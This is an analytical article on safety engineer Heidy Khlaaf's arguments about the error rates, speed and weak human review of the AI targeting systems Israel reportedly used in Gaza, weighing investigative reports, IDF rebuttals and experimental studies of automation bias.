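# Heidy Khlaaf on AI Targeting Systems in the Gaza War

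## What did Israel reportedly use in Gaza, and what is Khlaaf's standpoint?

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research institute. Since December 2023 she has argued that the AI systems Israel reportedly used to choose targets in Gaza make too many errors for that task, and that an officer's approval does not correct those errors. She also argues that such systems make it hard to hold anyone responsible when a strike kills the wrong people.

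Khlaaf has had no access to the systems. Like almost everyone outside the Israeli military, she relies on what journalists and human rights researchers have published, much of which Israel disputes.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Israel responded with a bombing campaign. By mid-December its military had counted more than 22,000 targets struck, at more than double the daily rate of its 2021 campaign in Gaza, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted more than 18,000 dead. Finding that many targets by hand would have taken analysts years, and Israel reportedly used software to speed up the work.

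### The three systems

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence branch, developed it, and the military has written about it on its website. The exact inputs are not public. Blaise Misztal, of a group that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, told Brumfiel that they probably include phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and readings from seismic sensors. Other programs first collect and classify this material. The Gospel is the last program in the sequence and gives a recommendation to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it on.

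The Gospel suggests targets much faster than human officers can. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, estimated that a team of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He thought the Gospel and its companion programs could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said the army went from finding 50 targets a year to 100 a day in the 2021 conflict. Their figures differ, but neither man is hostile to the Israeli military, and the Gospel's speed is among the better attested facts on this subject.

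The controversy began in November 2023, when +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call, published the investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community told the reporters that the Gospel's recommendations included the private homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members, many of them junior, and that the army then bombed those homes on a large scale. One former officer said that a person reviewed each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it.

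Misztal's group had already found a more technical problem in the 2021 version. The army had kept plenty of examples of what counted as a target but discarded the candidates its analysts rejected, so the developers had little data to teach the software what a target does not look like. Misztal hoped the army had fixed this by 2023, but whether it did is not publicly known.

Unlike the Gospel, which picks out places, Lavender rates people. *‘Lavender’* (2024), another joint investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, made the system public in April 2024. Its evidence came from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

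By their account, the army supplied the software with data on known members of two armed groups, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software identified characteristics these people shared and searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target.

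Nobody outside the military has seen the list of characteristics. The closest available description is in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then a senior officer and later the head of Unit 8200, about a "target machine" that closely resembles Lavender. His examples of such characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

Human Rights Watch, which examined the systems in September 2024, found a second clue in a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which an algorithm searches a large group of unlabelled people for those who resemble a much smaller group the army has already labelled as militants. Human Rights Watch believes the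 tool was Lavender or one that shares its technology.

Three figures from the Lavender investigation recur in almost every discussion of it, including Khlaaf's:

- The system flagged up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.
- It flagged about 10% of them wrongly, a rate that the army took from its own check of several hundred names.
- An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

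The first figure is a peak. A senior officer the magazine calls B. said that the total changed with the score threshold, and that his unit attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran short.

The army reportedly used several tracking programs to locate people it had already marked, so that it could strike them. +972 Magazine named one of these programs, "Where's Daddy?" Officers entered people's names, and the program followed them, apparently through their mobile phones. It alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered a given place, often the family home. The sources said the army preferred to strike people there, usually at night, because its surveillance data made them easier to find at home than anywhere else. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One of them recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

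### Israel's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a response to the Guardian, which had also reported on Lavender, the IDF wrote that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. They denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. According to the IDF, their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Commanders must then weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm.

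In the same response, the IDF "outright rejects" any policy "to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". It does not deny that Israeli aircraft struck suspected militants at home, and it maintains that members of an armed group are lawful targets.

The IDF (2024) published its fullest official explanation in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. It says the Gospel suggests physical objects that may merit an analyst's attention, and the analyst checks the basis for each suggestion against the underlying sources and any other relevant information. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the target, and an operational commander, who is not one of the analysts, decides whether to strike. The IDF says Lavender organises what the army already knows about members of armed groups, and that a person's presence in the database cannot by itself justify an attack. It adds that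 both tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of error. The Jerusalem Post reported that the IDF went further in comments to the Washington Post, crediting the tools with having "minimized collateral damage".

Nearly all of this concerns the rules analysts must follow. The IDF give no figures for how long analysts took, how often they rejected a suggestion or how accurate the suggestions were. Their account also seems partly inconsistent with earlier Israeli statements. On 2 November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", but the IDF later said that the tools cannot generate targets on their own. Perhaps "produce" only meant "propose". The 2023 presentation is harder to reconcile with the IDF's account, because a serving Unit 8200 officer described in it software for exactly the kind of prediction that the IDF now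 deny making. The denial could still be true if that tool was not Lavender and the army had stopped using it.

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the two sides contradict each other less than they appear to. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article from April 2024, he suggests that the IDF correctly describe what the tools are for and how the process should run, while the anonymous officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. He also points out that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. This reading seems sensible, though it assumes that the officers told the truth. A former military lawyer who replied to Elliott objected to that assumption. He wrote that unnamed sources may or may not be unbiased and well informed, and that it is just as reasonable to suppose that the IDF used the technology to comply with the law and reduce harm to civilians.

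### What remains unverified

Both sides agree that the Gospel and Lavender exist and that intelligence analysts use them. Human Rights Watch independently confirmed that the Israeli military has a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not confirm any other technical details. It also could not document when and where the army used any of these tools, or how much officers combined them with other intelligence. No public record shows how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how many of the Gospel's suggestions led to a strike.

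The figures of 37,000, 10% and 20 seconds all come from the same small group of anonymous officers. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not a second source for them. It is also unclear how long the army worked this way. The magazine's sources said blanket approval of Lavender's lists began about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. By April 2024, according to the sources, the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes.

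More testimony came in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, which its directors introduced in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026). The film draws on conversations with 24 Israeli military or intelligence whistleblowers, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). These witnesses far outnumber the earlier six, but they are also anonymous. Yuval Abraham, one of the two directors, also wrote both of the +972 investigations, so the film extends his reporting and cannot independently confirm it. The army issued a detailed rebuttal on 1 October. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the army denied letting AI select targets, and *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that it questioned whether the witnesses were qualified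 to testify.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Whether AI "selected" the targets depends partly on whether the systems were decision-support systems or autonomous weapon systems. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. By both the officers' and Israel's accounts, the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? are decision-support systems. The IDF deny that AI chose targets autonomously, but the officers did not quite claim that it did. They said that a person approved each strike but that the approval meant very little.

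Khlaaf thinks the distinction makes little difference in practice. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, she called it "pretty superficial", because people under the time pressure of war tend to accept the software's recommendations.

### Khlaaf's standard

Khlaaf's objection comes from her work as a safety engineer. Before joining OpenAI, she worked on nuclear, defence and aviation systems, where her job was to prevent equipment failures that could kill people. At OpenAI she was a systems safety engineer and helped create the company's first frameworks for evaluating its models. By December 2023, when she first commented on Gaza, she was engineering director of AI assurance at Trail of Bits, a technology security firm. She later moved to AI Now.

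Safety engineers in those industries ask whether a machine is reliable and accurate enough for a stated purpose, not whether it is impressive or beats the previous one on average. They expect an answer before anyone uses it where failure kills. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf shows why the purpose matters with the example of a language model that makes a mistake in an email, which has little consequence. The same error rate in a system that recommends targets kills people. She also expects somebody other than the developer to do the checking, and complains that AI companies which sell to militaries are "grading their own homework".

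She contrasts this discipline with what AI companies call "AI safety", which she thinks has shifted its focus from whether today's systems work to hypothetical dangers from superintelligent machines. Researchers who study those dangers would dispute the word "hypothetical", but her argument about Gaza does not depend on whether they are right.

Whether Khlaaf can object to Lavender without having seen it depends on who bears the burden of proof. If whoever deploys a system must first show that it is fit for its purpose, she can object, because Israel has published no test results and so has not shown the public that Lavender is fit to help decide whom to kill. An army may test its software in secret, however, and according to the officers, this one did check a sample. Khlaaf also makes the stronger claim that the systems are inaccurate, which the burden of proof alone cannot establish.

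### Her statements on Gaza

Most of Khlaaf's statements about Gaza are brief comments to the press. The first was about the Gospel and came nearly four months before the Lavender report.

- **December 2023, NPR.** She told Brumfiel that AI systems have a record of high error rates, and that automating targets with them is "not far from indiscriminate targeting".
- **October 2024, "Mind the Gap".** This research paper, which she wrote with colleagues, deals with the military use of foundation models, meaning general-purpose AI models that developers train on very large amounts of data.
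- **February 2025, Associated Press.** She commented on the news agency's investigation into Israel's military use of commercial AI models.
- **April 2025, Anadolu.** She told Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, that the use of imprecise AI models would make mass civilian casualties normal.
- **October 2025, Gizmodo.** "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions," she told the technology site, in a comment that the AI Now Institute lists among her press appearances.
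- **August 2026, Democracy Now!** In a longer interview with Democracy Now!, she discussed Gaza alongside the 2026 war on Iran, on the release of a report by AI Now and the monitoring group Airwars about AI in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from gathering intelligence to striking a target and assessing the result.

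## How often do such systems err, and what follows?

In December 2023 Khlaaf told Brumfiel that AI systems draw "statistical and probabilistic inferences and correlations from historical data", which she distinguished from reasoning and factual evidence. Applied to Lavender, this means that a high score shows that a man's data resemble those of men the army already suspected, but does not show that anyone has found out what he does. Khlaaf called automated targeting "not far from" indiscriminate because it relies on such inferences and because AI has a record of errors in work that demands precision.

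The outputs are inferences, but that doesn't establish how often they are wrong. Human analysts also infer from incomplete evidence, and a statistical inference can be right nearly every time. The argument therefore depends on the error rates. In December 2023 none were public for any of the Israeli systems, and Khlaaf was reasoning from AI's record elsewhere.

### What the 10% measures

The 10% error rate comes from +972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender. According to the magazine's sources, the army randomly sampled several hundred people whom Lavender had already marked. Intelligence staff checked the names by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas.

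The 90% is therefore an estimate of Lavender's precision, meaning the share of people it flags who really belong to the category. It doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people marked at the peak, Lavender marked 3,700 of them wrongly. The investigation does not include this calculation, which counts people wrongly marked, not people killed.

"90% accurate" can also mean something much worse. In an invented example with round numbers, an army applies a test to 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are members of an armed group. The test gives the right answer for 90% of the members and 90% of everyone else.

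| | Members | Other men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27,000 | 47,000 | 74,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 423,000 | 426,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 470,000 | 500,000 |

Only 36% of the 74,000 flagged men are members. There are so many non-members that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more false alarms than there are members. For 90% of the flagged men to be members, the test could wrongly flag only 3,000 of the 470,000 non-members, an error rate of about 0.6%.

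The 36% therefore doesn't apply to Lavender, because the 90% it was calculated from measures something different from Lavender's 90%. If the officers described the check correctly, Lavender sorted people far better than the test in the example, which helps the army's case. But there are reasons to doubt that Lavender's 90% held up in use.

Sampling error is the smallest of these problems. With 300 names, the margin would be about three or four percentage points either way. The staff's definition of a correct answer matters more. The magazine says at one point that they checked for affiliation with Hamas, and at another that the remaining 10% did not belong to its military wing. Those are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed its police. If affiliation was enough to count as correct, fewer than 90% of the marked people were fighters.

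The score threshold also fell when targets ran short, and the senior officer B. said that under broader definitions of a Hamas operative, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. If the scores are at all informative, people just above a lowered threshold are less likely to be militants than those above the old one. The peak of 37,000 presumably came at a low threshold, so the estimate of 3,700 errors may be too low.

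Conditions in Gaza were also changing. Human Rights Watch recounts that on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered all residents of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. Over the following months, many civilians must have moved and changed phones repeatedly, which are two of the warning signs in Yossi Sariel's book. It is not known whether Lavender uses those signs or whether the army adjusted it. But mass displacement is a good example of the problem Khlaaf described to Democracy Now!, that AI fails in situations unlike its training data and that war produces many of them.

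Finally, the army could bomb the wrong person even when the name on its list was correct. B. said that most of the mistakes happened when a marked man had given his phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else, and the army then bombed that person at home. Checking whether the listed people belonged to Hamas would probably miss these mistakes.

### Faults in the training data

Some of the errors may come from the software's training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. He worried less about those individuals than about everyone who resembled them. Software trained on a rescue worker's pattern of calls will find similar patterns across the whole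 population, including among civilians.

A manual check may not expose this fault. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition as the team that labelled the data, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification.

Human Rights Watch also worries about Israel's legal definitions. The military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, and similarly broad categories in Lavender's training data would lead the system to flag even more people. Human Rights Watch has no evidence that the army used such categories in the training data. It also says that positive-unlabelled learning, the method in the Unit 8200 presentation, relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" when applied to a whole population. That seems too strong, because the method can work well. But its developers need an independent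 way to measure how often it is wrong, since most of the people it scores have no confirmed label.

The Gospel's known fault, the lack of rejected targets in its training data, is of this kind. A workshop and a rocket store may look much the same from the air, and the developers most needed the cases in which an analyst had told them apart. This finding is more credible because JINSA, Misztal's group, is sympathetic to the Israeli military, and the task force behind its *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) consisted of retired senior US officers. However, the assessment concerns the 2021 version of the system and gives no error rate.

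An army can correct such faults during a war if it investigates its strikes and feeds the results back into the software. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found no sign that Israel was doing so. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written about nine months into the war, he writes that the army had reportedly stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If that is right, the army may not know how often it hit the wrong person.

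### The American figures

Khlaaf often supports her case with figures for US systems. In March 2026 she told PBS that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program, had scored as low as 30% in some situations and 50% on average, which she called "not far from flipping a coin". On Democracy Now! that August she put the baseline reliability of military AI at 30% to 60%.

She credited the 30% to an investigation from two years earlier, without naming it. That investigation was probably by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson recalls that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps demonstrated Maven to her in about 2023, before she published a magazine article on it. Her 2026 book, *Project Maven*, includes a similar figure and an explanation for it. According to the book review *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the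 time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The models also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

So the 30% figure is a low point, for models working against a background they had not been trained on. It probably does not describe the version of Maven that US forces used against Iran in 2026. The comparison with a coin is also misleading, because a coin is right half the time only when there are two equally likely answers. Software that must find a vehicle in an image and identify its type would be right far less than 50% of the time by guessing.

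Khlaaf's other example is an Air Force model. She told PBS that its owners thought it was 90% accurate, but that it managed 25% in practice. The source is a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Military Times dates the episode to 2021. The experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. On the second task it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90% figure was the algorithm's own confidence in its answers, and no one had measured accuracy at that level. The 25% came from a test, not from operations.

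Khlaaf's version is therefore slightly inaccurate, but what actually happened may support her argument better. Officers who set a threshold on a score from 1 to 100 trust that the score means what it appears to mean. Simpson's example shows that, after a change a person would barely notice, a model can be mostly wrong and still give high confidence scores. He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

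Neither American case involves the kind of task Lavender performs. A tester can check whether software has correctly identified a missile, but membership of an armed group is not so clearly defined. One of +972 Magazine's sources asked whether a man counts as a Hamas operative if he helps the group without taking a salary, or if he has left it. The American percentages therefore can't show whether Lavender is more or less accurate than those systems. But the tendency of such models to fail when conditions change is relevant to Gaza too.

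Recognising an object correctly may do little to prevent civilian harm. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his account. If he was right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged what it was. Shabibi also examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but the increase can't be attributed to the software because the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified.

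### Errors in a chain

Since July 2026 Khlaaf has put more weight on how errors in one system affect the next. *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the interactive project by Airwars and AI Now that gave her August interview its title, follows a fictional attack through six stages:

1. sensors and data
2. surveillance
3. intelligence and identification
4. selection
5. strike
6. post-strike assessment

In the story, an algorithm scanning satellite images flags unusual truck traffic at a disused community centre, and the army starts tracking every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text that software translates as including the words "launching soon", and no human translator is free to check the dialect. The phrase triggers an emergency protocol. Registration records link the phone to a 30-year-old man, Christo. A scoring system much like Lavender, as the officers described it, gives him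 seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as an enemy fighter. Because of the emergency, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. He sees machine-translated social media posts, some calls and online contacts with soldiers, and three trips past a base. He runs out of time and confirms the score.

This example is fictional, so it can show how errors arise but not how often. In it, a doubtful translation creates urgency, which keeps anyone from examining a doubtful score. The pieces of evidence also overlap. A man who lives among soldiers will know some, call some and drive past their base, so three apparent confirmations may all reflect where he lives.

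If each of six steps in a chain were right 90% of the time, all six would be right in 53% of cases, provided that errors were independent and nothing later corrected them. Neither condition can be assumed. The share could range from 40%, if no two errors fell in the same case, to 90%, if the errors all coincided. Errors that cause one another, as in Christo's story, tend to fall in the same cases. That leaves more cases free of error but makes the bad ones harder to spot, because the results of every stage appear consistent.

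Adding systems can also reduce error. If the army in the earlier invented example ran a second, equally accurate and independent test on the 74,000 flagged men and kept only those who failed both, it would be left with 24,300 members and 4,700 others. Precision would rise from 36% to 84%. Sylvia similarly recommends corroborating an identification with other kinds of intelligence. Khlaaf's point about chains of systems is strongest where later systems reuse earlier ones' data or conclusions, and how far they did so in Gaza is not public.

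### Speed

Khlaaf has lately argued that speed makes these problems worse and helps excuse them. In a press comment that the AI Now Institute reproduced, she called it dangerous to sell speed as strategic "when it's really a cover for indiscriminate targeting". She told PBS that fast but inaccurate language models might become "a high tech version of carpet bombing".

Speed can have military value. Robert Ashley, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency who served on JINSA's task force, told Brumfiel that the point is to "make decisions faster than your opponent". Some targets, such as a rocket launcher about to fire, are gone within minutes. But the reports about Lavender mostly concern junior militants asleep at home, where it is much harder to see what the military would have lost by spending an extra hour on checking.

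At any given error rate, a faster system also produces more wrong targets. Tal Mimran's estimate implies that the Gospel is at least 50 times as fast as a team of officers. If so, its error rate would have to be at most one fiftieth of theirs for it to produce no more wrong targets per month than they do. According to Just Security, the IDF counted more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war, or about 440 a day.

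"Cover" is a claim about motives, and the evidence for it is thinner. The officers described superiors shouting for more targets, which is pressure, not concealment. Israel's spokesman, Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari, was also fairly open about the priority. Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, quotes him as saying of the bombing that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

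### Would people do better, and does the law set a rate?

Khlaaf gives no human error rate for comparison in these interviews. Without one, we can't tell whether a 10% error rate is higher or lower than the one it replaced. B. preferred the software because he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The IDF says its tools made the human-led process more accurate, but it hasn't published a comparison either.

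There may be no good human baseline to compare Lavender with. Before the war, officers built a case against each of a few dozen senior commanders by cross-checking evidence, and according to B. the army did not routinely track junior members. The realistic alternative to Lavender was probably a much shorter list. Khlaaf's standard as a safety engineer also does not depend on the comparison, since a system can outperform tired and grieving officers and still be unfit for the job.

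Her use of "indiscriminate" is a separate problem, because the word has a legal meaning. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a method that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The law sets no maximum error rate. Killing a civilian through an honest and reasonable mistake does not by itself make an attack indiscriminate.

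A known error rate still matters legally. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian and require all feasible precautions, and an army that knows one name in ten is wrong has a reason to check each one again. Sylvia writes that a low enough threshold could produce an "effectively indiscriminate campaign". Few people would dispute that description if an army bombed everyone on a list that was 36% militants. The description is harder to defend at 90%, and Khlaaf's "not far from" reads better as an engineer's judgement than as a legal finding.

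### Misidentification or policy?

The strongest objection to Khlaaf's emphasis on accuracy is that most of the civilians may have died in strikes on correctly identified militants. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and on several occasions over 100 for a senior commander. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save expensive munitions, and these often brought down the whole house. One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians inside.

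In another invented example, an army makes 100 strikes on such houses, everyone inside dies, and 10 of the 100 targeted men are not militants. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians. Misidentification causes 110 of these deaths, those of the 10 men and the 100 people at home with them. Perfect software would spare at most those 110 people, because the other 900 die beside real militants.

Sylvia had reached a similar view before the Lavender report. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, he doubted that the Gospel was as capable as the press suggested, and judged that most civilian harm from Israeli air strikes was "intentional and accounted for", given how much the army knew about each site. The Lavender report later made him take the role of AI more seriously, but he still concluded that failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices".

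However, policy and software are hard to separate here. According to the officers, the army first decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a legitimate target at home, whatever his rank, and then found that it could not identify tens of thousands of people by hand. This created the need for Lavender, which made the policy workable. That sequence supports Khlaaf's argument about speed more than her argument about accuracy, since a more precise system would have served the same policy at the same pace. She also told Democracy Now! that responsibility should always lie with those who design such systems and those who choose to deploy them.

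## Does human approval catch the errors, and who answers for the rest?

Israel and the United States answer worries about faulty software by pointing to the people who approve each target. Khlaaf expects these people to catch few errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. She told PBS that decades of research have shown this tendency and that it persists even where the law requires a check. She thinks it is especially strong in the military, where operators often have only seconds to decide.

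Khlaaf's example is Maven, which the US military hopes to use to select 1,000 targets an hour, with about 20 people doing work that once took 2,000. Each person would have 72 seconds per decision, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay on the history of targeting. Khlaaf adds that Maven's interface obscures which output came from AI, and that large models are too opaque for a reviewer to see how they reached a result. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the output before anyone acts on it, would then have neither the time nor the means to disagree. She therefore considers the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial.

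The reviews that +972 Magazine's sources described fit her account. An officer who takes 20 seconds to confirm that a target is a man will notice a woman on the list, but he can't tell a fighter from a rescue worker. At that pace, one person working eight hours a day could review all 37,000 names in 26 days. Tal Mimran, who has worked on Israeli targeting, told Brumfiel that officers under pressure may feel that "life will be much easier if we flow with the machine".

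Automation bias may not be why the officers skipped the checks, though. A biased reviewer trusts the machine too much without noticing. The officers said they knew that about one name in ten was wrong and that the army had approved Lavender's lists wholesale. If that is true, they skipped the checks because the procedure let them, not because they overestimated the software's accuracy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a separate problem, and places the fault with senior decision-makers rather than the operator when procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training can make operators more sceptical, but it won't help much if their orders are to approve.

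Kahn and her co-authors also doubt the 20-second story, writing in a footnote that reports of seconds-long reviews were probably incorrect and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They cite one Washington Post article and don't go into detail. The reviews could still have been that short, since a commander can accept both a low score threshold and a short review.

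### Do soldiers over-trust software?

Until recently there was little experimental evidence from military personnel. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the usual reference, was a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Those who knew nothing about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

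In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw the advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

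The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than over-trust. This conclusion looks shaky because they counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as rejecting it, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who already had the right answer.

The experimental study closest to Gaza is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the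 gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns against relying too heavily on one experiment.

This result is awkward for Khlaaf because the participants came from the military she criticises. But the experiment compared trust in software with trust in people. Someone can trust software less than a colleague and still approve most of its recommendations, including the wrong ones. An experiment also cannot easily reproduce weeks of war with superiors shouting for more targets.

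*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best support for her view. In its first experiment, 135 people saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians, and then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of them. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, barely better than guessing. The researchers did not intend the task to resemble real military procedure.

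In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and the cadets decided whether to shoot. Some clips had AI-style labels on the objects in view, and some labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes.

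The most likely explanation for these differences is that only some participants could check the advice. The Australian cadets could see whether the man held a rifle or a camera, and the West Point cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An officer looking at a Lavender score is closer to Holbrook's participants, because a photograph doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. So Khlaaf's general claim that people defer to algorithms is too broad for trained soldiers, but her narrower claim about reviewers who can't check what they approve has decent support.

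More accurate software would not necessarily solve this. Research that Kahn and her co-authors cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If Lavender had been right 99% of the time, its reviewers would have had even less reason to look closely and would probably have missed a larger share of its errors.

### What would a working review need?

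American commanders give much the same reply as the IDF. In a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Retired officers made a fuller case in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Joseph Votel, who held Cooper's post from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his command left a lot of intelligence unused because it had too few analysts. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, said what matters is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

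Khlaaf could accept Deptula's test but would dispute whether militaries pass it, and the officers' assurances don't settle that. The same article quotes a Pentagon official's sworn statement that AI helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Many people work on such a campaign in parallel, so the pace alone doesn't prove that anyone skipped a check, but it leaves the question open.

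Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says a reviewer needs training, information, time and procedures that allow real judgement. It also argues that a military that chooses a faster method of attack can't use lack of time as an excuse. Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar writing in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, says a 20-second check of a target's sex can never satisfy the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, even if officers did it only occasionally.

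The reviewer also needs evidence that did not come from the software. Noah Sylvia of RUSI expected commanders to want several people to cross-check each target, and noted that this would cancel some of the time saved. The delay may be acceptable. A hundred analysts working eight-hour days could spend an hour on each of 37,000 names in about 46 days. An hour may not be enough, but it is far longer than 20 seconds, which suggests that the army could have checked much more thoroughly if it had wanted to.

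Some older evidence suggests that slower review helps. *Kill Chain* recounts a study of the air operations centre for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where American and British officers led different shifts. The British worked under tighter rules and reconsidered more strikes before approving them. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The study's author attributed this to their caution, although the tighter rules may also have led them to avoid the riskiest targets.

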